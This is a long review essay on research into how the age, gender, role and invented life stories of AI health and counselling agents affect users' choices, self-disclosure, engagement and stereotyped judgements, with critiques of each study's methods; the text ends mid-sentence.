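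We can't tell from these results whether the coach's gender affected anything. If students with female coaches had improved more, the cause could have been the coach's gender, the student's own gender or the satisfaction of getting what they asked for. Only three women had a male coach and only eight men had a female one, which is too few to separate these explanations. Researchers would have to ask students what they want and then randomly choose who gets it, as some trials of preference accommodation have done with treatments.

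At the end of the two weeks, Six and colleagues asked the students to explain their choice, and 206 gave a usable answer. Of these, 160 (77.7%) mentioned trust or comfort in talking to a particular gender about mental health, and 89 (43.2%) mentioned relatability, so at least 43 mentioned both. The researchers suggest that similarity explains the students' comfort with women better than stereotypes about female empathy do, but their categories don't distinguish between these explanations. Under comfort, they quote one student who repeats the stereotype that women have "a more nurturing nature" and another whose previous therapist was a woman. A third student gives no reason beyond "just my personal preference".

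Letting students design the coach's appearance may also have pushed them towards their own gender. 95 students made the coach look like themselves, and 77 made it look like someone they knew, such as a friend, a parent or a former therapist. One student picked a masculine coach because "I was making a model of myself". Students might have chosen differently if the app had offered two ready-made coaches.

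### What men choose

Similarity-attraction and the stereotype of the caring woman both predict that women will choose a female agent, so that choice is not evidence for one explanation over the other. Men's choices are more informative, because similarity-attraction predicts a male agent and the stereotype predicts a female one.

In *Voice and Choice*, Maxim, Cooks and colleagues (2025) showed 317 Black Americans aged 45 to 74 pictures of four virtual health assistants (a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man) and asked which one should tell them about screening for bowel cancer. About 90% of the women chose a female assistant, but only 59% of the men chose a male one. However, 85% of the men chose a Black assistant, so for them similarity seems to have mattered more in race than in gender. Trust may be part of the reason, as Maxim and colleagues note that Black patients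 often have less trust in health services. Half of the participants also said they would rather get the information as text with no assistant, so choosing one of the four did not always mean wanting an assistant.

A German experiment gave no support to the idea that people prefer a character of their own gender. In *Avatar Appearance Beyond Pixels* (Ashrafi, Graf and colleagues, 2025), 47 people answered health questions that six animated characters read aloud in turn, and then picked a favourite. About two-thirds of the men and two-thirds of the women picked a character of the opposite gender, though in a sample this small the pattern could be chance (p = .097). Clothing made more difference than the character's gender. The two characters dressed as doctors got 28 of the 44 recorded votes, and a woman in goth clothes got none. Female characters got 23 votes in total, male characters got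 19, and a beaver got 2. The participants were filling in a form about their symptoms, so they may have wanted someone who looked medically qualified. People who want to talk about loneliness might choose differently.

In another German study, no patient or professional asked for a male assistant. Immel, Hilpert and colleagues (2025), in *Patients' and Health Care Professionals' Expectations of Virtual Therapeutic Agents*, interviewed 20 hospital patients with depression, 11 of them men, about an assistant that would support them after discharge. The patients clearly preferred a female or "diverse" assistant (the German term for a gender other than male or female). Of the 30 professionals surveyed, 24 wanted patients to be able to choose the gender, three recommended a female assistant and three a diverse one.

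All these results depend on how the researchers asked the question. The students designing a coach had to pick a gender even if they didn't care. Lobato Rincón, Medina Sánchez and Tovar Bordón (2025), in *Perception and Decision-Making in Virtual Telepsychology Spaces and Professionals*, asked 310 adults in Spain about a human therapist they might see by video, and most chose "indifferent" when given that option. A female therapist came second, and only 16% of the men wanted a male one. Most men in the Australian survey had no preference either. So although 98% of female students chose a female coach, we can't conclude that 98% would mind a male one.

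A preference for female agents also appeared in a study unrelated to care. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Gender effect in human–machine communication*, asked Chinese students to imagine consulting a shopping chatbot about shirt sizes. Men and women both reported a stronger intention to use the female chatbots, all called Lily, than the male ones, all called William. But recordings of electrical brain activity from 31 of the students seemed to conflict with what the men reported. About a tenth of a second after a face appeared, a response that researchers link to attention (the N100) was larger in men when the face was male (p = .045). In women, two other early responses were larger for female faces. Ding and colleagues conclude that people pay more attention to their own gender.

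I would not put much weight on the brain data. The study used only three pictures of each gender, so a difference in hair or brightness could have produced the effect. The researchers also tested several responses at several places on the scalp, so one result just under .05 is unsurprising. The men may also have noticed a face without wanting its help, and the students never chatted with William or Lily.

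The share of men who chose a male figure ranges from 79% among students designing a coach to zero among patients with depression. Neither similarity nor the stereotype can explain that range on its own. Women's choices vary less, though the German experiment with six characters is an exception.

### A young adviser or an old one

Fewer studies have let people choose an agent's age. In *Motivations, Barriers, and the Potential of AI in Physical Activity Apps*, Choudhry, Mshvelidze and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 65 or over about exercise apps and showed them pictures of possible AI coaches, including a young man, a young woman, an older man, an older woman, robots, dogs and cats. Thirteen people said they preferred a human figure, but preferences on age were split. Some wanted an older coach, whom they saw as a peer with shared experience. Others associated youth with current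 knowledge about health. One woman thought a younger coach might be "more up-to-date" and more encouraging.

These people may have wanted different things from the app. A man over 75 who wanted a confidant pointed to the picture of the older man and said he could "have a beer with" him. The woman who chose a younger coach was thinking about the quality of the advice. She seems to have taken youth as a sign of up-to-date knowledge, whereas patients in the British psychiatric survey seemed to take age as a sign of experience. An app could more reliably show how current its advice is by citing its sources, which several participants asked for.

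An agent of the right age and gender can still fail to look like a peer because of its build. One woman said she knew "zero ladies that have abs like that at her age", and a man dismissed the idea of a coach with a six-pack, although another woman liked the idea of a very fit coach she could try to copy. Choudhry and colleagues used the first picture an image generator produced for each description, so people who rejected the "older woman" may have been rejecting that particular woman. All the participants were white graduates, and other people might choose differently.

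The German patients and professionals tended to prefer a middle-aged assistant. Professionals wanted it to "exude life experience" and not seem too young to older patients. Patients' views varied more, and one suggested an age between a teenager and a young adult.

Before language models became common in care, ter Stal and colleagues showed people pictures of eight agents, covering every combination of young or old, male or female, and expert or layperson. Both the general population and older people liked a young woman most and an older man least. The researchers then built their 2020 experiment with Sylvia and Egbert around these two extremes. This made the contrast as large as possible, but it also means the experiment can't separate the effect of age from that of gender.

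Even so, the result fits poorly with similarity-attraction. Thirteen of the 20 participants were older men, so Egbert resembled most of them in both age and gender. Only one participant preferred him, and that person could not say why. Yet ter Stal and colleagues recommend two different policies, matching the agent to the user's own age and gender in one place and to the user's preferences in another. Their evidence gives no reason to assign older men an agent like Egbert, and some reason to ask them which agent they prefer before assigning one.

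Straßmann, Krämer and colleagues (2020), in *Age-Related Differences in the Evaluation of a Virtual Health Agent's Appearance*, asked 46 older people, aged 71 on average, and 84 students to fill in a health diary with one of four agents: a cartoon human, a more realistic human, a cartoon robot or a voice with no body. A hidden operator chose the agent's replies, mostly from a script. The older people liked the agents more than the students did (3.01 against 2.39 on a five-point scale) and felt a stronger bond with them. The groups differed most over the cartoon human, which the older people trusted more (3.79 against 2.19 on average). The experiment did not vary the agent's age or gender, so it doesn't show which a retired person would choose. But it suggests that designers who test an agent only on students may learn little about how older people will react.

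The Spanish survey found a similar split over clothes. Younger people preferred formally dressed therapists of both genders, while people over 50 preferred the casually dressed man.

### Sorting the reasons

Most of the reasons people give for their choice involve similarity, past experience, safety or stereotypes. The reason matters to a designer because it affects what would satisfy the user.

The simplest reason is similarity. "I am a woman myself," one of the German patients said, and a student wrote almost the same thing. Some people expect the agent to share their experience, which software can't do, and others seem to want only a resemblance. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* describes research by Feijóo-García and colleagues on virtual humans for mental health support, in which similarity to the agent affected how people received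 it. The agent's look and sound often had more influence than information about its designer. If that holds generally, surface resemblance may be enough for many users.

Past experience can lead people to prefer or reject a persona for reasons that no designer could predict. One participant in the Dutch study disliked Egbert because the name was similar to that of an uncle, whom the participant considered spoiled. The German patients wanted the assistant to look like someone they knew, such as their own caregiver. One patient justified a female assistant by pointing out that Siri and car navigation systems are also women. But companies chose those voices and people got used to them, so this reason is not fully independent evidence that people prefer female agents.

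Safety came up often on 7 Cups, where women had learned to be wary of male volunteers. It seems to come up less with agents, perhaps because a scripted coach can't pursue anyone outside the app. But some of the professionals Immel and colleagues surveyed worried that a human figure could "trigger" patients or provoke negative transference, in which a patient directs feelings about someone from the past at the therapist or, here, the agent. A patient who was abused by a man might be unable to talk to a male face, even if its script is kind. These professionals preferred a non-human figure, and one suggestion was a wise owl with a sense of humour.

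The claim that women are more nurturing rests on a stereotype, and the idea that young coaches know the latest research probably does too. In such cases, the user wants a kind of behaviour and uses gender or age to guess who will provide it. A patient, gentle male coach might satisfy a student who wanted nurturing, once they had talked, but he would be much less likely to satisfy someone who chose a woman in order to feel safe. We can't tell from the trial's count of reasons how many students were in each group, because "trust or comfort" could cover any of the four reasons.

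When people can ask for anything, they may not start with age or gender. *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) describes people who wrote their own characters for a language-model chatbot. Five of them wanted a beloved pet, including one who described a funny, patient little dog called Lele. Others wanted a warm friend or another version of themselves. One participant created an influential senior who made them nervous, to practise talking to such a person. They would probably not have confided in this character, so a single stored preference for "female, 30" would serve them badly. If a menu offers only a man or a woman, every user will appear to prefer one of the two, including those who would rather have a pet.

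### From pictures to weeks of use

People made most of these choices after very little contact with the agents. Lobato Rincón and colleagues deliberately measured quick reactions and analysed only answers given within 20 seconds. Maxim and colleagues asked people to choose from pictures. Choudhry and colleagues warn that trust might change if people used a working system for a long time.

The preference seen in the Dutch pictures mostly disappeared after a short conversation. Sylvia had the most popular design and Egbert the least popular, but most of the 20 older people who used both had no preference, and some did not remember that there had been two agents. Most of those with a preference still favoured Sylvia, because she seemed friendlier or had discussed a more interesting topic. ter Stal and colleagues suggest that first impressions of an agent may fade as people use it. Participants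 may also have paid the agents little attention because the agents could not speak and participants had to read everything on the screen. Most participants thought the agents added nothing to the app.

Straßmann and colleagues ran a sharper test because they based their predictions on earlier interviews. Older interviewees had wanted realistic human agents with a body, and some thought cartoon characters were for children. But the older people who used an agent in the experiment trusted the cartoon human most (3.79) and the realistic human, which the interviewees had preferred, least (2.44). They bonded most with the voice that had no body. Only about a dozen older people used each agent, so these averages are rough, and the participants were not the same people as the interviewees.

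The student trial lasted longer, but its participants chose the coach's gender at the start and explained the choice only two weeks later, so their reasons may be partly rationalisations. Of the 170 students who gave a usable answer about how to improve the coach, 102 complained that its voice or manner was robotic. Gender was not among the main themes, but students who had chosen it themselves were unlikely to complain about it.

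An agent's early appeal can fade, as it did in the month-long British trial of friendlier language models, but first impressions could still affect whether people start using it. ter Stal and colleagues argue that an agent with the right look makes people more willing to use an app at all, and a new user often has only a name and a picture to go on. A choice from pictures might therefore be better at predicting who opens the app than who still uses it a month later. None of the studies that let people choose a persona asked them to choose again after several weeks.

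## Does an agent's age or gender change how much people disclose and how long they stay?

To find out whether an agent's age or gender affects how much people disclose, researchers have to compare it with another agent that uses the same words but has a different persona or none. Comparing it with a doctor mainly tests the effect of talking to a machine. People who tell Molly, an agent presented as a 28-year-old woman, things they have never told a doctor might confide just as much in Robert, 62, or in a nameless chat window, because none of these is a human being.

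### Do people tell machines more?

In the best-known early study of that effect, Lucas and colleagues (2014) had people talk to an animated interviewer, and told some that it was automatic and others that a person was controlling it. People who believed no human was listening disclosed more. According to *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, a 2025 review, some people in health screening are more willing to give personal information to a computer than to a human.

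The usual explanation is that people don't expect a computer to think less of them. In Liao's experiment with a mental health chatbot, 87% of participants agreed that the agent wouldn't judge them for what they said. One man told Liao that he hadn't wanted to share anything with a machine at first, but later became more open because he knew it wasn't human.

More recent evidence suggests that people don't generally confide more in machines than in humans. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies from 2003 to 2024 in which people dealt with either a human or an agent that performed equally well. Self-disclosure did not differ significantly between the two. Such a result can simply reflect too little data, but a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit "no difference" and "some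 difference", strongly supported "no difference". By the usual convention, this means the data were at least ten times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

The disclosure result draws on only some of the 146 studies, which covered 23 kinds of response. It is also an average, so people may still prefer a machine for subjects they find shameful. But results did not vary across the disclosure studies significantly more than chance would produce, so there is little reason to suspect large differences between situations. A clinic that replaces a nurse's questions with a chatbot's shouldn't expect fuller answers.

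If people confide in machines because they don't feel judged, making the machine seem more human could make them less willing to confide. Liao's evidence on this is unclear. She writes that people who found the agent more human-like felt less comfortable confiding in it, but the coefficient in her table is positive, which would mean that they felt *more* comfortable.

### Female, male and robot agents

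Liao's experiment tests the effect of an agent's gender fairly directly, because everyone got the same script. She randomly assigned 406 American adults to one of four female agents, one of four male agents or Robbie the robot, then asked them to rate from 1 to 100 how willing they were to continue. The average was 62.5 for the female agents, 58.2 for the male agents and 60.3 for Robbie. The 4.3-point gap between female and male agents is statistically significant but small. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of 30.4, so Cohen's d is about 0.14, and a randomly chosen user of a female agent would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of a male agent about 54% of the time.

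(Liao's own measure of the effect is much larger. Her table implies that the agent's gender explained 17% of the variation left over after the model's other variables. The test statistic in the same row of the table implies less than 5%.)

These averages also come from a statistical model that held several other ratings constant, including how fond people were of the agent and how useful they found it. If people wanted to continue more with Molly than with Jake because they were fonder of her, the model would remove this part of Molly's advantage, and the true gap would be larger than 4.3 points. The adjustment could also have exaggerated the gap, and the adjusted figures alone don't show which happened.

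Other results from the same experiment give less reason to prefer female agents. People were about equally likely to recommend the female agents (56.6), the male ones (55.8) and Robbie (56.7). The agent's gender did not significantly affect measures of the therapeutic relationship, including alliance and closeness (p = .10).

Liao's participants reported feeling less comfortable confiding in male agents than in female ones. The gap was 0.17 in her table and 0.13 in her text, or between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations if these are points on the five-point scale. Similarly, a study in drug and alcohol treatment found that both men and women more readily disclosed abuse to a female interviewer, though it measured what people disclosed, while Liao measured how comfortable they said they had felt. Comfort with handing over data, such as a phone number or a medical history, did not differ significantly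 by the agent's gender.

Liao found that people who had a stronger alliance with the agent did not write more words to it or rate what they had said as more sensitive. So even if a female persona improved the bond, we couldn't assume that it would also increase disclosure.

A second experiment found that a chatbot's gender did not by itself affect how much people disclosed. *Counseling Chatbot Design* (2024) describes a chatbot that conducted an intake interview, the first conversation in which a counsellor asks about a new client's problems. The experimenters varied the chatbot's gender, its personality and whether the interface included a visual cue. Gender and personality had no effect of their own on self-disclosure or companionship, but the visual cue reduced both.

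Some combinations of features did matter. In a summary of what appears to be the same experiment, Łukasik and Gut report that the visual cue reduced disclosure most when the chatbot was introverted, and that people felt more companionship with a chatbot of the opposite gender. The second result goes against similarity-attraction. It needs to be replicated before anyone designs around it, because the three features and the user's gender can combine in many ways, and each combination is another opportunity for a chance result.

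Łukasik and Gut also describe an experiment in which people talked about health with an agent in virtual reality. Matching the agent's gender to the user's did not significantly change how likeable people found it. People looked longer at an agent of the opposite gender, and these pairings slightly affected whether they picked a healthy snack. This is one of the few results on what people did rather than what they said, but choosing a snack is very different from confiding in someone.

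### What people wrote to a woman's picture

Stock, Schlögl and Groth (2023), in *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?*, measured disclosure from people's actual answers. They randomly assigned 178 people, mostly under 36 and living in German-speaking countries, to a chatbot that used the same wording but appeared as a stylised photo of a woman, a drawing of a robot or a plain circle. Four questions were open: what people like doing with friends or family, what they dislike about their looks, what scares them most, and why they love a particular person. The researchers counted each answer's words and scored its depth on twelve points, such as whether it contained shame, concrete details or an admission of failure.

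The researchers expected people to disclose least to the agent pictured as a woman. People disclosed more to it than to the agents pictured as a robot or a circle, but only about their greatest fear. In standardised mean differences, answers to that question were deeper with the woman by about 0.6 compared with the robot and 0.4 compared with the circle, and longer by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 compared with each. These effects are much larger than Liao's but less secure, because four open questions, two measures and two alternative pictures gave 16 comparisons in which the woman could have come out ahead. After a strict correction for 16 comparisons, only the difference in depth between the woman and the robot would remain statistically significant (p = .002 before correction).

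On one of the closed questions, people who saw the woman's picture reported giving up their seat to strangers more often than people who saw the circle did (p = .006). This may also be chance. If it isn't, people most likely exaggerated their good manners to a human face, since random assignment should have spread the polite people evenly between the groups. In that case, a face could encourage people to write more about their fears but make them less truthful about their behaviour. A service that asks about drinking or missed medication needs truthful answers more than long ones.

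The experiment can't show that the woman's gender mattered, because there was no picture of a man. Any human face might have had the same effect. If so, the result conflicts with *Counseling Chatbot Design*, where a visual cue reduced disclosure. Schlögl (2023), in a summary with the same title, suggests that a still picture may have avoided the eeriness of almost-human figures, and that answering in private may have made everyone more open.

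A human face may increase satisfaction more than disclosure. *Do anthropomorphic chatbots increase counseling satisfaction* describes an experiment in which 374 American adults had simulated counselling with a chatbot that had either a human face or a less human design. The human face increased satisfaction and the intention to use the chatbot again, seemingly by building rapport. This supports giving a counselling chatbot a face, but not specifically a woman's face.

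Researchers have studied age much less. *Improving User Experience of Virtual Health Assistants*, a 2021 review of about 40 studies, includes just one that compared a younger-looking agent with an older-looking one. People were somewhat more satisfied with the younger agent but no more willing to use it, and the study did not measure disclosure or engagement. Liao didn't vary how old her agents looked.

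### A chatbot that sounded like a woman

An effect can be near zero on average and still be large for a few people. In some settings, a woman may be unwilling to discuss certain subjects with a man at all. For *Designing Around Stigma*, Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026) built a menstrual health chatbot for young women in Lahore, where many people regard menstruation as unclean and schools don't teach about it. They describe women who wash used cloth pads before throwing them away so that male refuse collectors won't see the blood. *Purdah*, the religious and cultural practice of concealment, also discourages explicit talk about the body.

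The chatbot runs on a language model and answers through WhatsApp, using material that a gynaecologist selected. It can write in Roman Urdu, the Latin-alphabet form that many Pakistanis use for everyday messages. Urdu verbs often show the speaker's gender, so "I can" is *sakta hoon* from a man and *sakti hoon* from a woman. The chatbot's grammar made it sound female, and one user who had been hesitant then felt more comfortable with it. Shahnawaz and colleagues found that the gender women perceived in the chatbot interacted with their beliefs about purdah and affected how comfortable they were asking intimate questions.

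Thirteen women used the chatbot for two weeks, sent 403 messages (about two a day each) and then gave interviews. Interviews are a good way to uncover reasons that a designer would not have thought to ask about. A questionnaire written in advance would probably not have included an item about verb endings. The hesitant user's account also shows that a grammatical cue alone, without a face, voice or life story, can matter to a user.

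The interviews can't show how many women in Lahore would react as she did, because thirteen students from public women's colleges are too few and too similar to represent them. They also can't show that she asked more questions as a result. The study had no male-sounding version of the chatbot, and other features could have made a woman comfortable, including privacy, familiar language and vetted information. People are also often wrong about what caused their own feelings. The messages record real behaviour, but without a comparison group they can't show how the grammar affected it.

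Even so, the case is stronger than a single anecdote about taste, because it fits a well-documented social rule. If a woman believes it is immodest to discuss her period with a man, she has a reason to avoid a chatbot that writes like a man, even if she knows it is software. American adults recruited online to discuss their "biggest challenge" mostly have no such rule, so we can learn little about women in Lahore from Liao's small average effect. An experiment there would be easy to build, since the designers could change a few verb endings and keep the advice the same.

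### Different roles for younger and older users

An agent's persona usually includes a role as well as an age and gender, and people may react to the role. Nißen, Rüegger and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Health Care Chatbot Personas With Different Social Roles*, with 251 German-speaking adults aged 19 to 65. Their chatbot offered a programme for changing one's personality and took one of four roles: a representative of a university institute, an expert called Dr. Change, a peer called Milo or Mila who had supposedly completed the programme, or the user's own inner voice. The peer and the inner voice used emojis, small talk, jokes and the informal German *du*, while the institute and the expert used the formal *Sie*.

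Among the 202 people randomly assigned a version of the chatbot, its role had no significant overall effect on closeness, bond or intention to use it. But people under 40 tended to give higher ratings to the institute and the expert, while people of 40 or over tended to give higher ratings to the peer and the inner voice. The older group felt a much stronger bond with the inner voice than the younger group did (by 1.19 points, p < .001), which was the clearest difference. The younger group was more willing to use the expert (by 0.81 points, p = .03).

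Within the older group, no role did significantly better than any other, so the results don't support giving older users a peer. The only significant difference within either group was that younger people bonded less with the inner voice than with the institute. Nißen and colleagues suggest that older people have more life experience and so more faith in their own judgement. This is plausible, but someone of 41 counted as older, so the result may not apply to the people in their seventies for whom care services often design agents.

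The experiment also can't separate the effect of the agent's age from the effects of its other features. The designers changed the age and accessories in the pictures to make the expert look professional and the peer look ordinary, and they also changed the language. A younger user who liked Dr. Change may have liked an older face, a pair of glasses, a doctor's title or the lack of emojis.

The remaining 49 people could choose a role after reading descriptions of all four, and 29 of them chose the peer. They felt a stronger bond with it than people randomly assigned to it (5.28 against 4.54, or about 0.7 standard deviations) and were more willing to use it. Nißen and colleagues conclude that free choice improves how people see the chatbot. However, the comparison isn't quite fair, because the randomly assigned group included people who would have chosen a different role.

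If sorting explained the whole gap, the 59% of people who would have chosen the peer would have rated it 5.28 even when they got it at random, and the other 41% would have averaged about 3.5 to bring the group down to 4.54. The ratings would then have varied more than they did, so sorting probably explains some of the gap but not all of it. Whether the gap comes from sorting or from the act of choosing hardly matters to a service, because users who choose get both a role that suits them and any satisfaction that comes from choosing it. It does matter to anyone who wants to know whether a peer is a better role, which this comparison can't show.

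Women reported a bond 0.45 points stronger than men did, whichever role they got. This can mislead a service that compares its personas using ordinary records. If most women choose a female coach, as they did in the student app trial, that coach will tend to get higher ratings just because more of its users are women.

### Personas that resemble the user

Liao also compared agents of the participant's own race with agents of another race. Alliance averaged 3.49 with same-race agents and 3.36 with different-race agents. Neither score differed significantly from the 3.44 for Robbie, the robot, so a service worried about mismatches could get about the same alliance from a robot without asking anyone's race. Matching by race did not make people significantly more comfortable with disclosure.

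Language models can give an agent a more specific resemblance to the user by inventing a character to fit what the user has just said. In *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026), people described a worry about work to a chatbot. A language model then wrote five characters who had faced the same worry but differed in traits such as age and profession. One was a 26-year-old computer science graduate who had struggled to get into AI research. The user picked a character, and the chatbot spoke as that person for the rest of the conversation.

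Oh and colleagues randomly assigned 210 people to this system, to a chatbot with no persona or to one that made only general remarks such as "I've felt that too". They analysed 170 conversations after excluding people who failed an attention check or went off topic. The invented characters got the highest ratings for rapport, with the largest gains in relevance and the sense of a bond. They also scored higher on engagement and willingness to talk again. General remarks achieved much less than characters with a fitting story.

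Disclosure in this experiment was observed, although a language model did the scoring. It rated how deeply each message disclosed something personal, and the researchers then calculated how often a user's deep disclosure followed one from the chatbot:

| Chatbot | Share of user replies with deep disclosure, after a deep disclosure by the chatbot | Share after the chatbot's other messages |
|---|---|---|
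| No persona | Too few to estimate | 38% |
| General remarks | 43% | 45% |
| Character with the user's worry | 62% | 25% |

Oh and colleagues read this as a sign that the characters encourage people to respond in kind, but the 62% figure doesn't show that users disclosed more in total. After the character's other messages, users disclosed deeply only 25% of the time, compared with 38% for the chatbot without a persona. The character would have to tell a personal story in about 35% of its messages to match that rate, and in about half of them to match the chatbot that made general remarks. The model may also have told personal stories mainly when the conversation had already become personal, in which case the user's mood would explain part of the pattern.

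Oh and colleagues acknowledge that letting users pick their character may have inflated the ratings, because neither of the other groups had a choice. The experiment is still relevant to age and gender, because the characters always shared the user's worry but did not have to share the user's age or gender. This fits the simulation of online peer support in which matching people by topic did better than matching teenagers with teenagers. A woman of 30 who has just lost her job may get more from a man of 55 who "has been through it" than from another woman of 30 who hasn't.

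The 55-year-old man is a chatbot persona, so any life experience it describes is invented. Oh and colleagues describe career advice as a comparatively low-risk setting, but warn that in mental health or trauma recovery, invented experience could lead people to trust a chatbot too much or put off getting professional help.

### A chatbot that says it has recovered

In *Collective Voice*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested such a persona with 26 people who had eating disorders. Support from people who have recovered seems to help with these illnesses, partly because it shows that recovery is possible. But few recovered people are available as mentors, and some find their own symptoms return when they do this work. A chatbot can't relapse, so Choi and colleagues built one called RecoveryTeller that spoke as somebody who had fully recovered. It told a short story about its recovery, then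 made a suggestion based on it. A second chatbot, WellnessBot, offered similar guidance as a mentor with no history of illness.

Every participant used each chatbot for ten days, with a break of at least four days in between. This crossover design lets researchers compare each person's reactions to the two versions, so differences between people, such as how talkative they are, are less likely to obscure differences between the chatbots. The 26 participants therefore provide more information than they would in two groups of 13. However, participants could easily notice what had changed between the versions, and may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

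People felt more emotionally supported by RecoveryTeller than by the other chatbot, and they felt a stronger bond with it. But feeling understood did not automatically make them believe its advice. They trusted advice from either chatbot when it was specific, well grounded and practical. Many came to see the two as complementary, and their preference depended on the situation.

The doubts about credibility make sense because RecoveryTeller's story is invented. If a human mentor says that eating breakfast every day helped her, that is evidence that it helped at least one person. The same sentence from RecoveryTeller is not evidence that it helped anyone. The story can still comfort users or make a suggestion easier to imagine, but it gives them no reason to believe the advice more, and those who forget that it is invented may believe the advice too much.

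RecoveryTeller's instructions specified a medical history but no age or gender, so the experiment isn't evidence about Molly or Robert. It does suggest that the parts of a persona can have different effects. A life story may strengthen the bond, while the quality of the advice determines whether people believe the advice.

### Dropout and symptoms

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to agents of different ages or genders and then recorded who dropped out or whose symptoms improved. Liao asked about willingness to continue after a single conversation. Nißen and colleagues compressed three "days" of a programme into about 16 minutes, and called for research on treatment outcomes and on whether people actually share sensitive health information. People often don't do what they intend to, so neither result shows who would still be using the agent a month later. The student app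 trial did measure depression, but the students had chosen the coach's gender themselves.

Liao's result allows a rough estimate of how many more people might stay with a female agent. If half of the people with a male agent stay for a month, and the whole difference of 0.14 standard deviations in willingness carries over into behaviour, then about 56 in 100 people with a female agent would stay. Six more people in every hundred would be worthwhile for a large service, especially since changing a name and a picture costs almost nothing. But the difference probably wouldn't carry over in full, and it might not last. In the month-long British trial, the friendlier chatbots lost most of their lead in engagement over twenty sessions, and a name and a picture seem at least as likely to lose their appeal as users get used to them.

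## Do users apply gender and age stereotypes to agents?

People were slightly more willing to continue with Liao's female agents than with her male ones, although both used the same script. They may have expected a woman to be a better listener. Nass, Moon and Green (1997) found in *Are Machines Gender Neutral?* that people bring similar expectations even to a desktop computer with a voice. One computer taught participants about several subjects, including love and relationships as well as computers. A second tested them, and a third commented on how well the first had taught. The words were the same whether the voices were male or female.

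People rated a female-voiced computer as a better teacher of love and relationships than a male-voiced one, and as a worse teacher of technology. When another computer praised the teaching computer, people thought the teaching computer more competent if the praise came in a male voice. The computer giving the praise seemed less friendly when its voice was female, which fits a stereotype that women shouldn't judge others. Men and women reacted alike, and afterwards they denied that the voices had influenced them.

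Later experiments have supported the result about subjects better than the results about authority.

### Feminine and masculine tasks

In *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine*, Videira and DeAndrea (2026) measured how credible people found an assistant that appeared female or male and carried out a stereotypically feminine or masculine task. Credibility combined competence, trustworthiness and goodwill. People did not prefer female assistants overall. Assistants that seemed very feminine were the most credible on feminine tasks and the least credible on masculine ones, while the credibility of masculine assistants did not depend on the task.

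Averaging across tasks can hide a pattern like this. In an invented example, people rate a very feminine assistant's credibility at 5.5 out of 7 when it comforts someone and 4.1 when it explains a tax form, and rate a masculine assistant's at 4.8 for both. Both assistants average 4.8, even though gender considerably affects the score for each task.

The 1997 experiment compared female voices only with male ones, so it couldn't show whether the task changed opinions of the female computer, the male computer or both. According to Videira and DeAndrea, it changes opinions of the feminine one. A care agent usually has to do both kinds of work, so Molly might gain credibility when a user is upset and lose it when the same user asks whether two medicines are safe together. Robert's credibility would stay about the same.

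However, "very feminine" describes how participants perceived the assistant. The researchers could randomly assign a female appearance, but not that perception. People with strong ideas about gender may both see more femininity in an assistant and care more about whether it suits the task. So the result doesn't show that making Molly look more feminine would make her more credible as a comforter.

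People apply gender stereotypes to robots too. Grassini and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier studies in which people evaluated robots more positively when the robot's apparent gender, including voice and name, fitted the stereotype of the job, such as healthcare or security. The usual preference can also reverse, depending on which trait people value. People often prefer male agents for technical work, but in a 2025 driving study mentioned by Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026) in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, stereotypically feminine caution counted in an agent's favour.

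People also use stereotypes to infer an agent's gender from its task. In *How Can I Help You?*, participants expected an agent with no set gender to be more masculine in stereotypically male situations and more feminine in stereotypically female ones. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025) cites research in which people tended to perceive ChatGPT as male unless the researchers emphasised abilities such as emotional support. Many users of a counselling app may therefore think of its agent as a woman, even if the app gives the agent no gender.

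### Does authority still sound male?

In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2025) tested a modern version of the evaluating computer. They randomly assigned teams of three a human or AI manager, presented as male, female or without a gender. The manager then chose one member for an award. People had no strong preference between managers beforehand. Afterwards, the winners viewed male managers more positively than female ones, whether the manager was human or AI. This fits the 1997 finding that people give more weight to praise in a male voice.

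A larger follow-up did not find the same bias. Han and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,505 people in total, who worked together to identify a robber in a visual puzzle. An AI manager then supposedly picked the best player for a £0.50 bonus, but the choice was random. In the first experiment, 1,157 people read a short description of the manager as "she", "he" or "the manager". It portrayed the manager as either a confident problem-solver or someone cautious who tended to give in. The manager's gender had no significant effect on any of six ratings, including fairness, trust and leadership. The description of competence did affect ratings, mainly among people who had not received the bonus.

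In the second experiment, 1,348 people saw a face instead of a description. The researchers had made the faces by repeatedly asking other people which of two blurred images looked more like, for example, a highly competent woman, and then averaging the images they chose. This time people rated feminine-looking managers as more competent and more trustworthy than masculine-looking ones, the reverse of the bias Han and colleagues had predicted. But the effects were tiny. Perceived gender explained 0.9% of the variation in competence ratings and 0.6% in trust ratings, while whether the person had won the bonus explained about 6% and 7%.

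Han and colleagues conclude that faces trigger gendered judgements that text does not, which is plausible but not established by their two experiments. The first could reliably detect only effects that explained at least 1.4% of the variation, so it could easily have missed effects as small as those in the second. The researchers also sorted the faces by each participant's rating of how feminine they looked, which they collected only after the manager had announced its decision, so participants who had come to like the manager might have rated its face as more feminine. If the conclusion is right, a chat window headed "Molly, 28" should produce weaker stereotypes than an animated Molly.

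These experiments differ from care because counsellors don't give bonuses. But care agents sometimes have to tell users unwelcome things, for example that they are drinking too much. If Nass, Moon and Green's results apply here, people would take this less well from Molly than from Robert. In the follow-up by Han and colleagues, however, the manager's gender made little difference to people who got bad news.

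### Trust and exploitation in a game

Rating an agent costs participants no money, so some researchers study how people treat agents when money is at stake. Bazazi and colleagues used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and made the points worth real money. If both cooperate, each gets 70 points, and if both defect, each gets 30. If only one defects, that player gets 100 and the cooperator gets less than 30.

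The 402 British participants first played two rounds with partners that had no gender label. They then played one round with each of eight partners, labelled as a human or an AI bot and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with any gender. In reality, a computer picked every partner's move at random. Participants also predicted what the partner would do, which let the researchers infer one of four motives:

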